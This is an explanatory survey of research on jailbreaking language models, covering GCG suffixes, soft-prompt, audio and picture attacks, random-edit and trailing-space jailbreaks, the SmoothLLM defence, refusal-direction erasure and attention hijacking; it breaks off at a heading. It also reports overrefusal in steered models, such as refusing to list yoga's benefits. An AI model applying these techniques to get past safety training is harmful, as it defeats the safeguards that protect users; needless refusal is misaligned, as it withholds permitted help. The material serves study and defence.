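A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. If each value can move up or down by as much as 16 steps out of 255, it has 33 possible settings, or about 5 bits, ignoring values too close to 0 or 255 to move the full distance.

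| What the attacker controls | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 32,000 | 15 |
| Twenty tokens | 32,000²⁰ | 299 |
| A picture, each value changed by at most 1/255 | 3¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸ | 239,000 |
| A picture, each value changed by at most 16/255 | 33¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸ | 759,000 |

Changes to the picture within the 16/255 limit offer about 2,500 times as many bits as the twenty-token suffix. A text would need about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, to offer as many. Changing only 20 pixels at fixed positions within the same limit offers about as many options as the suffix.

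The count says nothing about how many of the options work. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured what the bits can achieve. An activation is a number that a model computes on the way from input to output. Fort added a freely chosen vector to the activations just after the embedding lookup, with no limit on its size, and tried to make the model produce an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that he could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of input positions he controlled, a:

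t_max = κ · a.

For Pythia-70M, a small open model, κ was about 24, so controlling the vector at one position was enough to determine about 24 tokens of output. For a version with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was well over 100.

Fort then attacked Pythia-70M through ordinary tokens. He went through the first positions of the text in order, tried all 50,304 tokens at each, and kept the best. κ was only 0.12, so forcing one output token took about eight input tokens. An attack on vectors was about 200 times as powerful per position.

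The bit counts predict most of this difference. Each position of Pythia-70M holds a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total, while a token holds 15.6 bits. If every bit of input gave the same amount of control, vectors would be 525 times as powerful as tokens. The vector attack needed 21.7 bits of input for each bit of output, and the token attack needed 8.3. Tokens were somewhat more efficient, which Fort attributes to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. This gap in efficiency would also close if only about 6 of the 16 bits in each number had any useful effect, and Fort doubts that the model uses all 16.

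This comparison changes both the search method and the number of options. In another experiment, Fort kept the model and optimiser the same but let the vector attack alter only a random half, quarter or eighth of the numbers. The length of text he could force the model to produce fell roughly in proportion. This is direct evidence that having fewer options weakens an attack, even when optimisation is equally smooth. Fort concludes that tokenization is a powerful defence because it reduces the attacker's options so much.

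His exchange rate applies to exact sequences of random tokens, which are about the hardest possible output to force. At 0.12 output tokens per input token, twenty input tokens would control only two or three output tokens. Yet GCG's twenty-token inputs usually made Vicuna-7B produce much longer harmful strings. Those strings were readable English, which a model is far more likely to produce than random tokens, so forcing them took fewer bits of control. GCG also searched more effectively than a single pass through the token positions would.

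Ending a refusal takes even less information. If one suffix in a million ended a refusal, an attacker would need only about 20 bits to pick one out, and a twenty-token suffix can carry 299 bits. The limited number of possible suffixes could protect a model only if working ones were extraordinarily rare, so it is a poor explanation for why text attacks failed to end refusals.

The number of possible edits matters much more when the edits are very small. Replacing one token in a ten-token request gives about 320,000 possible texts, or 18 bits. If one such edit in a million ended the refusal, and those edits were scattered at random, about 73% of requests would have no one-token edit that worked. If working changes were equally rare for pictures, almost every picture would still have a vast number of them at 1/255 per value. Text could therefore be more stable than pictures under tiny edits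 simply because it has far fewer possible tiny edits.

### Whether text is harder to optimise

Two searches for strings of the same length on the same model have the same number of options. The exact-string tests by Zou and colleagues met this condition, and GCG often succeeded where the two methods based on real-valued vectors always failed, so the difference must come from the search method. The known-answer test isolates the search method in the same way.

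Much of the difficulty is in converting a good vector into a real token. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a projection gap, in which a prompt made of optimised vectors stops working once each vector is replaced with the nearest token. A 2023 method called PEZ tries to fix this by converting the vectors into tokens before every calculation of the loss, so that the loss is always measured on a prompt someone could type. PEZ still performed poorly at ending refusals in the tests reported in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) notes that the final conversion loses precision built up during the vector search, while methods like GCG choose their candidate tokens from noisy gradients.

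An attacker who runs an open model can feed it vectors directly instead of tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) did this with several open models, including Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attack appended one or more vectors, not tied to any token, to a harmful request. It kept the model's weights fixed and at each step adjusted all the added vectors at once to make an agreeing reply more likely. The models began to agree after nine steps on average. The attack reached 100% success on every model except Vicuna, where a single vector reached 99.4%.

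These rates are generous because they count a request as broken if any reply during the optimisation complied. For Llama-2, one configuration scored only 68.5% when Schwinn and colleagues counted just the first moment the target reply appeared. They also counted replies as successes if they lacked stock refusal phrases, though a separate classifier rated replies under attack as significantly more toxic on most of the models. The replies were, if anything, more predictable as text than normal ones, so the attack had not just made the models produce gibberish.

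GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2 with twenty tokens, so replacing tokens with vectors made a large difference. But it also changed all three conditions at once. A vector can take far more values than a token, a gradient step can improve it smoothly, and the model was never trained on vectors that match no token. Near-total success with vectors therefore shows that refusals are unstable in the larger space of vectors, but not that an equally effective string of tokens exists, nearby or elsewhere.

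### Attacks through speech, and newer picture attacks

If continuous inputs were always easier to attack, sound would be easier to attack than text. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, tested this on four models that accept both speech and text. They used GCG to optimise a text suffix, and gradient steps to optimise a faint disturbance added to a sound recording. They ran each search for 1,000 steps on eight harmful requests and measured success on 480 others.

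The audio attacks were consistently weaker than the text attacks. Suffixes of 16 tokens ended refusals on 59% of requests to Qwen2.5 Omni and 90.9% of requests to Qwen2 Audio. The text search also converged within a few hundred steps, while the audio search improved slowly.

The audio attack was weak even though it had far more options than a token suffix. Krishnan and colleagues limited the disturbance to 0.001 at each point of the sound wave. If an eight-second clip has 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, and 0.001 is a fraction of full volume, this limit leaves about 770,000 bits, almost exactly as many as the picture limited to 16/255. Sixteen tokens carry fewer than 300. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes speech dampens the disturbance. If so, most of those bits never reach the language model. An attack's strength depends on how many options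 make a difference inside the model, which can't be determined from the size of the input alone.

The comparison between sound and text is unfair because the audio had to stay close to the original recording, while the suffix could be any string. A louder disturbance might have worked better than the suffix. The comparison still refutes the rule that a continuous input with many dimensions always gives the attacker an advantage.

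One of the four models, Gemma 3N, looked stable when attacked through text. Even with 64 tokens, GCG succeeded on only 3.0% of requests. But Krishnan and colleagues ran a fairly light search, testing 32 candidates per step compared with 512 in the original GCG experiments. Audio alone also had little effect on Gemma. The attack began to succeed when they optimised the text and audio together, most clearly when the recording was music. Across the models, the joint attack raised success rates by 1.5 to 20 times. The separate text and audio results had therefore overstated how stable Gemma is when both inputs change.

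How easily a picture can be exploited also depends on the attacker's goal. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 (about 13/255) and asked four open models to describe the pictures. The attack produced a wrong description at least 93% of the time on every model. When the goal was the description of a second picture chosen at random, it succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

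The 2% for Phi should not count as proof of stability. Zini and colleagues optimised the output of the vision encoder without running the language model, which saves computation but may miss pictures that would change the final description. Their results also show that the search was imperfect. Any change allowed under a limit of 0.10 is also allowed under 0.20, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the limit grows. Yet the success rate on Granite-Vision fell from 47.1% to 45.9%. The drop is within the variation between runs, but doubling the limit brought no gain. A failed search on pictures is weak evidence of stability too, when the goal is specific and the search takes shortcuts.

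### Whether training makes the difference

Safety training consists largely of text. MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna unchanged and trained part of the adaptor that connects it to the vision encoder, mostly on captioned pictures. Vicuna had therefore learned to refuse harmful requests without receiving vectors made from pictures. An adversarial picture might succeed partly because it produces inputs that the safety training never covered.

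Training affects how easily a given search succeeds. ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on the chat version of LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, with the same number of attack tokens. But GCG's later success on Vicuna shows that a search can have a low success rate even when working suffixes exist. Training can make the loss harder to reduce step by step while leaving many suffixes that stop the model from refusing.

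Fort's measurements give a rough idea of the size of the effect when the optimiser and the number of options are fixed. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, both Microsoft models with 1.3 billion parameters, have the same vector length and vocabulary size. Controlling one position dictated about 43 tokens of output on Phi-1, 78 on Phi-1.5, and 128 on Pythia-1.4B, which has vectors of the same length. These two- to threefold differences are substantial, but much smaller than the 200-fold difference between vectors and tokens on Pythia-70M. However, Fort measured control over random text, and the effect of training on refusals could be larger.

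Strong refusal training on text greatly improved one model's ordinary behaviour but did not give it similar protection against adversarial pictures found by search. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which they considered the most thoroughly safety-trained open model of the time. With no attack, it produced toxic continuations for 9.2% of the provocative prompts, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. An adversarial picture raised its rate to 52.3%. This increase of 43 percentage points was larger than the increase for MiniGPT-4.

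Accuracy on ordinary pictures is also a poor guide to robustness. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate on the unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were larger. The two models differ in design as well as training, so the result can't be attributed to training alone.

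A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model to refuse harmful requests despite adversarial pictures, adversarial suffixes, both or neither, and then attack every copy through both kinds of input. If pictures were still much easier to attack with after equal training, differences in training could not be the main explanation. The experiment could also limit the picture attack to 20 pixels, which would give it about as many options as a 20-token suffix while keeping the optimisation nearly smooth. If this limited attack still overcame refusals more often than GCG, the advantage of pictures would come mainly from easier optimisation.

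## Random edits to ordinary prompts and to attack strings

A search can find an input near a prompt that makes a model stop refusing, but it can't show how common such inputs are. To measure that, an experimenter can edit the prompt at random many times and count how many edits change the model's behaviour. The share that do is the density of failing inputs near that prompt, and it depends on how the edits are drawn. Average-case stability requires this density to stay below a chosen tolerance.

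A count of the edited prompts that a model complies with can mislead, because chat systems normally pick their tokens at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability the model gives it. If a model complies with an unedited request 5% of the time at temperature 1, it will comply with about 5% of edited copies even if the edits do nothing. To measure the effect of the edits, an experiment has to run at temperature 0 or give the unedited prompt as many tries as the edited ones.

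### Random suffixes

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, compared GCG with short suffixes whose tokens they drew at random from the vocabulary. They attached each suffix to a harmful request and ran the model once. On one set of 100 requests, the random suffixes succeeded 6% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 1% on Qwen2.5-3B, and never on Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025.

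The models ran with their default settings, which normally include random sampling. The comparison has no figures for requests without a suffix, but another experiment in the same paper provides a rough substitute. In that experiment, Ciosek and colleagues set aside the requests that each model answered without any attack, which were 26 of 320 for Qwen2.5-3B and 40 of 320 for Llama-2-7B. The table compares those shares with the suffix results on the same 320 requests.

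| Model | No suffix (separate experiment) | Random suffix | GCG, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.1% | 5.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.5% | 8.1% | 17.2% |

The random suffixes did no better than no suffix, so there is no sign that they weaken refusals. This doesn't prove that they strengthen refusals, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways. On Qwen2.5-3B, the large gap between random and optimised suffixes must come from the choice of tokens. The evidence from Llama-2 is weaker, because 25 steps is a short search and GCG beat the unedited requests by less than 5 points.

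### Random changes to characters

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, separated the effect of the edits from the effect of sampling more carefully. They took 450 requests of the kind that safety training teaches models to refuse, and made 25 randomly edited copies of each. The edits affected 5% of the characters, or about five in a 100-character request. Some inserted a random string at one place in the request, while others changed, added or deleted characters throughout it.

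Their main tests used temperature 0, where the unedited prompt always gets the same reply, so any difference must come from the edit. They then repeated the tests with random sampling. According to their description of the experiment, the unedited request also got 25 tries in this comparison, but a caption to the results gives only one. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

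| Model | Temperature | Unedited | Random suffix | Random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 15.1% | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 26.0% | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 23.6% | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 44.9% | 33.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 14.0% | 16.9% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 34.0% | 16.9% | 25.3% |

At temperature 0, random deletions raised the rate by 12 to 16 points, while random suffixes raised it by only 2 to 4. With sampling, the gain from deletions shrank on two models and became a loss on Llama 3.1. Random suffixes did worse than the unedited request on all three models.

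Vega and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies complied, and its errors account for part of the remaining gain. They checked 1,220 cases by hand. Where no reply had complied, the judge still marked 2.4% of unedited requests as successes, compared with 12.5% of those with random suffixes and 10.7% of those with deletions. Random suffixes raised the success rate by only 2 to 4 points but the false alarm rate by about 10, so the gain may not be real.

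One can correct for the errors roughly. If a is the judge's false-alarm rate, b the rate at which it misses real successes, and r the true success rate, then the measured rate is

m = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a.

Solving for r on Llama 2 gives 14% for unedited requests and 23% for those with deletions at temperature 0, and 26% for both at temperature 1. For Llama 3, the figures are 24% and 36% at temperature 0, and 47% for both at temperature 1. These figures assume that the judge makes the same errors on every model, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They suggest that a few missing characters make the models answer some requests they would otherwise refuse, but a person who can ask 25 times gains little by adding typos.

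Deletions may have a larger effect than suffixes because they change the request's own tokens. Vega and colleagues suggest that a misspelled request can keep its meaning while looking unlike anything in the safety training, whereas a model can ignore a separate block of noise.

They also tested a copy of the chat model Zephyr trained to refuse harmful requests even when a 20-token GCG suffix was added. It resisted random suffixes of that length or longer, but was less resistant to shorter ones. It also refused more harmless requests as the suffix grew. Some of its apparent stability therefore came from refusing any request that ended in gibberish, which a test using only harmful requests would have missed.

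### Heavier edits and more tries

Edits made a much larger difference in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly capitalized letters, scrambled them and altered characters in 159 requests, while trying to keep them readable, and sent up to 10,000 edited copies of each request to commercial and open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78% of the requests within 10,000 tries, compared with 0.6% when each was sent once without edits.

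Hughes and colleagues ran both of the controls needed to test whether most of that increase came simply from asking 10,000 times. With 500 tries at temperature 1, edited copies succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests across three commercial models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for 500 unedited tries. When they repeated the full attack at temperature 0, success fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between, so most of the effect remained.

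Edits mattered much more here than for Vega and colleagues because they were heavier and there were many more of them. The models also differed in how often they answered unedited requests. Llama 3 answered 45% of them when sampled, so typos could add little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever answered them, so repeating a request word for word rarely helped.

Even so, individual successes depended partly on luck. Hughes and colleagues took the edited prompts that had worked and ran each another 100 times at temperature 1. They worked again in 46% of runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A list of edits that each succeeded once therefore includes both edits that reliably end a refusal and edits that happened to get an unlikely reply.

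### One space, a new layout, other words

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added a single space to the end of the model's input, and most of the eight open models they tested then answered harmful requests at very high rates. They traced the effect to training data, where the contexts in which a single space occurs as a token make the model more likely to begin a list. Because the cause is systematic, luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. The result also shows that a refusal can depend on a single character, which experiments with twenty-token suffixes could not establish.

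A random test could easily miss this failure. If an experimenter appends one character chosen at random from the 95 that a standard keyboard can print, the density of failures would be about 1%, the chance of drawing a space. But a program that routinely leaves a space at the end of its input would trigger the failure every time.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) also varied the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. When prompts included a few solved examples, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. Accuracy is averaged over many questions, so sampling luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But 76 points was the largest gap found, and a typical format change would have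 a smaller effect. The tasks also did not involve refusals.

Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works on one model correlates only weakly with how well it works on another. A density measured on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of the density on another, even for the same edits.

The effect of rewording a request is harder to interpret than the effect of reformatting it, because the new words may ask for something slightly different. Vega and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that a model may answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the request is put in the past tense. A question about how people once did something is close to a question about how to do it, but a reader could reasonably take it as a question about history. To measure stability under paraphrase, an experimenter has to decide for each pair of prompts whether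 both deserve the same answer.

### What repetition does to a small density

When few edits change a model's behaviour, a user who makes one accidental typo is much safer than a system that faces thousands of attempts. Suppose one random edit in 1,000 ends a refusal. The chance that 1,000 independent edits all fail to end it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. After 3,000 edits it is about 95%. A model that passes a test of average-case stability with a 1% tolerance can therefore still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who tries enough random edits, without any optimisation.

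This arithmetic applies to one prompt with a fixed density, and it can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many prompts. Suppose one request in ten has a density of 1 in 10 and the other nine have a density of zero. Then 100 tries succeed on 10% of requests, because no number of tries can break the other nine. Applying the formula to the average density of 1 in 100 would instead give 63%.

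Data from Hughes and colleagues show the same kind of slowdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41% of the requests within 100 tries. If every request had the same density, it would be about 1 in 190, and the model would have answered over 99% of the requests within 1,000 tries. It had answered 78% after 10,000. Some requests were much harder than others, and largely the same ones were hard across models. The rank correlation of difficulty was 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models.

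*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured this spread on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to a request's embeddings instead of editing its text. In the paper's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a typical request failed on about 1.2% of tries, a request one standard deviation easier on about 7%, and a request one standard deviation harder on about 0.2%. Biroli chose the amount of noise to bring the rates into the range of 1% to 5%, so only the thirtyfold spread is informative.

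Biroli also separates the number of edits, N, from the number of replies sampled for each edit, M. Let p be the chance that a particular edited prompt gets a harmful reply. The chance of at least one harmful reply to a request is then

1 − [average over edits of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ.

The formula shows that the chance of success in 100 tries can depend on how they are divided between different edits and repeats of the same edit. Suppose 1% of edits always work and the rest never do. Trying 100 edits once each succeeds with probability 63%, but trying one edit 100 times succeeds with probability 1%. Now suppose the edits make no difference, and every copy of the request has a 1% chance of a harmful reply. Both ways of spending the 100 tries then succeed with probability 63%. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by varying N and M separately, but not from a single count of successes.

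*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the edits or the system under test involves some randomness. Sending an identical prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 amounts to about one try. The paper recommends that experimenters report how many distinct replies they received.

### Random edits to a successful attack

All these experiments start from a request that the model normally refuses. One can also start from a request with a working GCG suffix, edit it at random, and count how often the refusal returns. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) did this in *SmoothLLM* for Vicuna and Llama-2, where the unedited suffixes worked on 98% and 51% of requests. The success rate fell by at least half at nearly every level of editing they tried. With the more effective kinds of edit, changing 10% of a suffix's characters brought the success rate below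 1%.

Their defence, SmoothLLM, is built on this fragility. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the incoming prompt, and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random. The edits can fall anywhere, since the system doesn't know whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it starts.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each reply is harmful, and take a majority vote.
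4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

To predict how well the vote works, Robey and colleagues assume that each suffix has a threshold, k. The attack still works if fewer than k of the suffix's characters change, and fails otherwise. Real suffixes won't have such a sharp limit, because some characters matter more than others, but the assumption allows a worked example.

In SmoothLLM's Llama-2 experiments, prompts averaged 168 characters, of which the attack suffix made up 95. Suppose the attack fails when at least k = 8 characters of the suffix are changed. SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters in each copy of an average prompt, or 16 characters, and about nine of these usually fall in the suffix. In roughly one copy in five, fewer than eight do, and the attack still works.

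A majority vote over ten copies amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If each copy still succeeds with probability 0.2, the attack succeeds only when six or more copies do, which has a probability of 0.6%. If each copy succeeded with probability 0.8, the attack would succeed 97% of the time.

In the calculation, 0.2 is the chance that one particular suffix survives an edit. As with repeated tries, an average over many suffixes cannot replace it. If 20% of suffixes survived every edit and 80% survived none, the average would also be 0.2, but 20% of attacks would get past the vote.

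With more than six copies, and edits that replaced characters with random ones, the vote cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. With two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. A majority of two requires both copies to comply, so a single edited copy on Vicuna must have succeeded at least 13.9% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the rate below 1% when only the suffix was edited. The difference may arise partly because SmoothLLM garbles the request as well as the suffix. Robey and colleagues note that the model often replies to heavily edited prompts by saying that the question makes no sense, and that several judges count such a reply as a successful attack.

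With ten copies, the defence runs the model ten times for every prompt, though this takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to find a suffix with GCG. It also makes ordinary answers worse, because harmless prompts get the same random typos. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, 20 copies with 5% of characters changed reduced Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so each model lost about a fifth to a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy at following instructions fell steadily as the percentage of changed characters rose.

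Robey and colleagues also tried a version of GCG aimed at the defended system. It did no better than the ordinary version, but one failed search is weak evidence that no attack can get past the vote.

### Rare strings that are themselves fragile

In these tests, random suffixes hardly ever stopped a model from refusing a request. When a suffix did, random changes to it usually made the model refuse again. Suffixes that work can thus be rare overall and still fairly rare among close variants of one that works. A model can be stable on average around a request, fail in the worst case, and recover after most random edits to the suffix that exposed the failure.

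This is compatible with GCG's success, because GCG keeps only the best of the many swaps it tests at each step. A random edit is much more likely to undo the search's progress than to add to it, especially if it changes nine characters at once.

SmoothLLM uses this by replacing the model's answer to the exact prompt with its usual answer across randomly edited copies. An attacker then needs a string that still works in most of those copies, which is a much stronger requirement than working unedited. If the model is stable on most edited copies of an attacked prompt, the vote can protect it against a search for isolated failures. It offers no such protection where most of the copies also fail.

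### Attacks in plain language

An attack written in ordinary sentences can still work after most small random edits. A language model, like a human reader, can understand a paragraph with 5% of its letters wrong. If an argument or a fictional setting got the model to answer, the misspelled version may do the same.

Robey and colleagues tested this with PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request in plain language until another complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. It had cut GCG's success roughly 100-fold on Vicuna and 50-fold on Llama-2. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) likewise reports that character edits protect moderately against PAIR and have an unfavourable effect on ordinary performance. It proposes voting over edits that preserve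 the prompt's meaning.

However, a successful plain-language attack isn't always evidence of instability. Vega and colleagues observed that PAIR tends to soften the requests it rewrites. In one of their examples, the original request was to insult a parent who had posted about a daughter's ballet performance. PAIR changed it to a request for a tactful but disappointed review of the dancing, and the model wrote constructive criticism. The judge counted this as a successful attack, but the two requests call for different answers, so even a perfectly stable model could answer the second and not the first.

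When a rewritten request keeps its harmful content and still works with typos, the failing inputs form a dense cluster. Randomly editing that prompt will turn up more of them almost immediately. A tester who starts from the original blunt request is unlikely to reach the cluster, because changing a few characters will not turn the request into a story or an argument.

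## What a suffix does inside the model, and why it transfers

Edit distance counts twenty random tokens and twenty optimised tokens as equally large changes, but usually only the optimised ones stop the model from refusing. A distance measured inside the model might distinguish them. If the optimised suffix greatly changes the model's internal representation of the prompt, edit distance was a poor measure of similarity. If the representation hardly changes, the instability is in how the model turns that representation into a reply.

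In these models, no position in the text can draw on later ones, so a suffix cannot change anything the model computes at the request's own tokens. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its reply from the final-layer vector at the last position of the prompt, so a suffix that changes those probabilities must have changed that vector. Experiments still have to find out which aspects of the prompt that vector no longer represents.

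### The refusal direction

At each position, a model keeps a running vector of activations, and every layer adds to it. Chat systems also wrap the user's message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the message and the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a sign of refusal at these template tokens:

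1. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at each template position and layer.
2. They subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gave one candidate vector per position and layer.
3. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the vector that best removed refusals when erased and best caused them when added, while changing the model's behaviour little otherwise.

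To erase the direction from an activation x, they computed

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is the chosen vector scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers and r̂ pointed along the first axis, erasing it would turn (6, 8) into (0, 8).

Arditi and colleagues did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusal. It is less certain what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could stand for harm or danger.

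"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests. The activations at the last position pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests, and still did after a random suffix of the same length was added. With the adversarial suffix, the activations pointed along that direction only about as much as they did for harmless requests. Two suffixes at the same edit distance from the request therefore had very different effects inside the model, although this is evidence from one suffix on one small model.

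A model's refusal signal can weaken while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgment of harm. Some jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

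This may resolve a conflict that Arditi and colleagues point out. An earlier study had found that adversarial suffixes hardly alter a model's internal representation of harmfulness, while their own suffix strongly suppressed refusal. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. The suffixed prompt would then stay close to the original in the harmfulness signal but move far from it in the refusal signal, so the model would still register the harm but fail to act on it.

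Refusal probably also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those over safety and those over missing abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. A suffix could suppress the direction an experimenter measures and leave others intact.

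### Suffixes aimed at the refusal signal

In July 2026, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* searched directly for suffixes that lower the refusal signal, rather than finding a suffix first and then measuring the signal. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with one suffix per method and 200 search steps. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that contained no stock refusal phrase, and the shares that two automatic judges, Llama Guard and HarmBench, classified as harmful.

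| Change to the prompt or model | No refusal phrase | Harmful, Llama Guard | Harmful, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The best suffix did almost as well as erasing the direction when measured by the phrase count, but the judges found a wide gap between the two. The phrase count is a poor measure here because it gives a score of 39% even with no attack. Lowering the refusal signal with a suffix usually changed how Llama-2 worded its reply but seldom got it to provide harmful content.

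The paper concludes that refusal is spread across the model, because the suffix aimed at all layers and positions scored 91%, against 84% for the suffix aimed at only one. But the two suffixes rank in the opposite order on HarmBench, and the paper acknowledges that the broader target may simply have given the search a more useful gradient.

A separate test covered four sizes of Gemma 3, using a different search and scoring success by the phrase count. Success fell as model size increased, from 100% to 58%, 34% and then 0% on the 12-billion-parameter version, though the smallest model became incoherent when it scored 100%. All Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain the decline. The paper suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions, but the test did not measure refusal directions in Gemma. The 0% result is also weak evidence that no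 suffix works, because it came from one limited search.

### How suffixes capture attention

Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. It consists of many units called heads. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix.

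Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each fitted to a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests.

To find which path the suffixes work through, the experimenters took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between the suffix and different later parts of the text. Blocking the path to the template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. Blocking the path to the template still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes when the experimenters supplied an agreeing opening themselves, so the loss of that opening does not fully explain the failures.

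They also ran the reverse test, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens in 300 failed attacks with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. What happens at a few template tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all of these attacks and sufficient for most.

To measure how far a suffix dominates those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output Y at the last template position into the parts that come from different stretches of text. The dominance of a stretch T is

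D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²,

where Y_T is the part that comes from T. The scores of all stretches add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75.

GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other additions, including a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output and the request almost none. The suffix can't change anything at the request's own tokens, but the refusal signal can still fall because the positions just before the reply hardly attend to those tokens. Later tokens of the reply can still attend to the request, which is presumably why the model goes on to answer it.

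Attention capture also suggests a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On test sets where GCG prompts succeeded 60% of the time, this reduced success to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about 2 points. The team did not search for suffixes against the defended models, so an attacker might find some that work with weaker attention.

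### Universal suffixes and transfer

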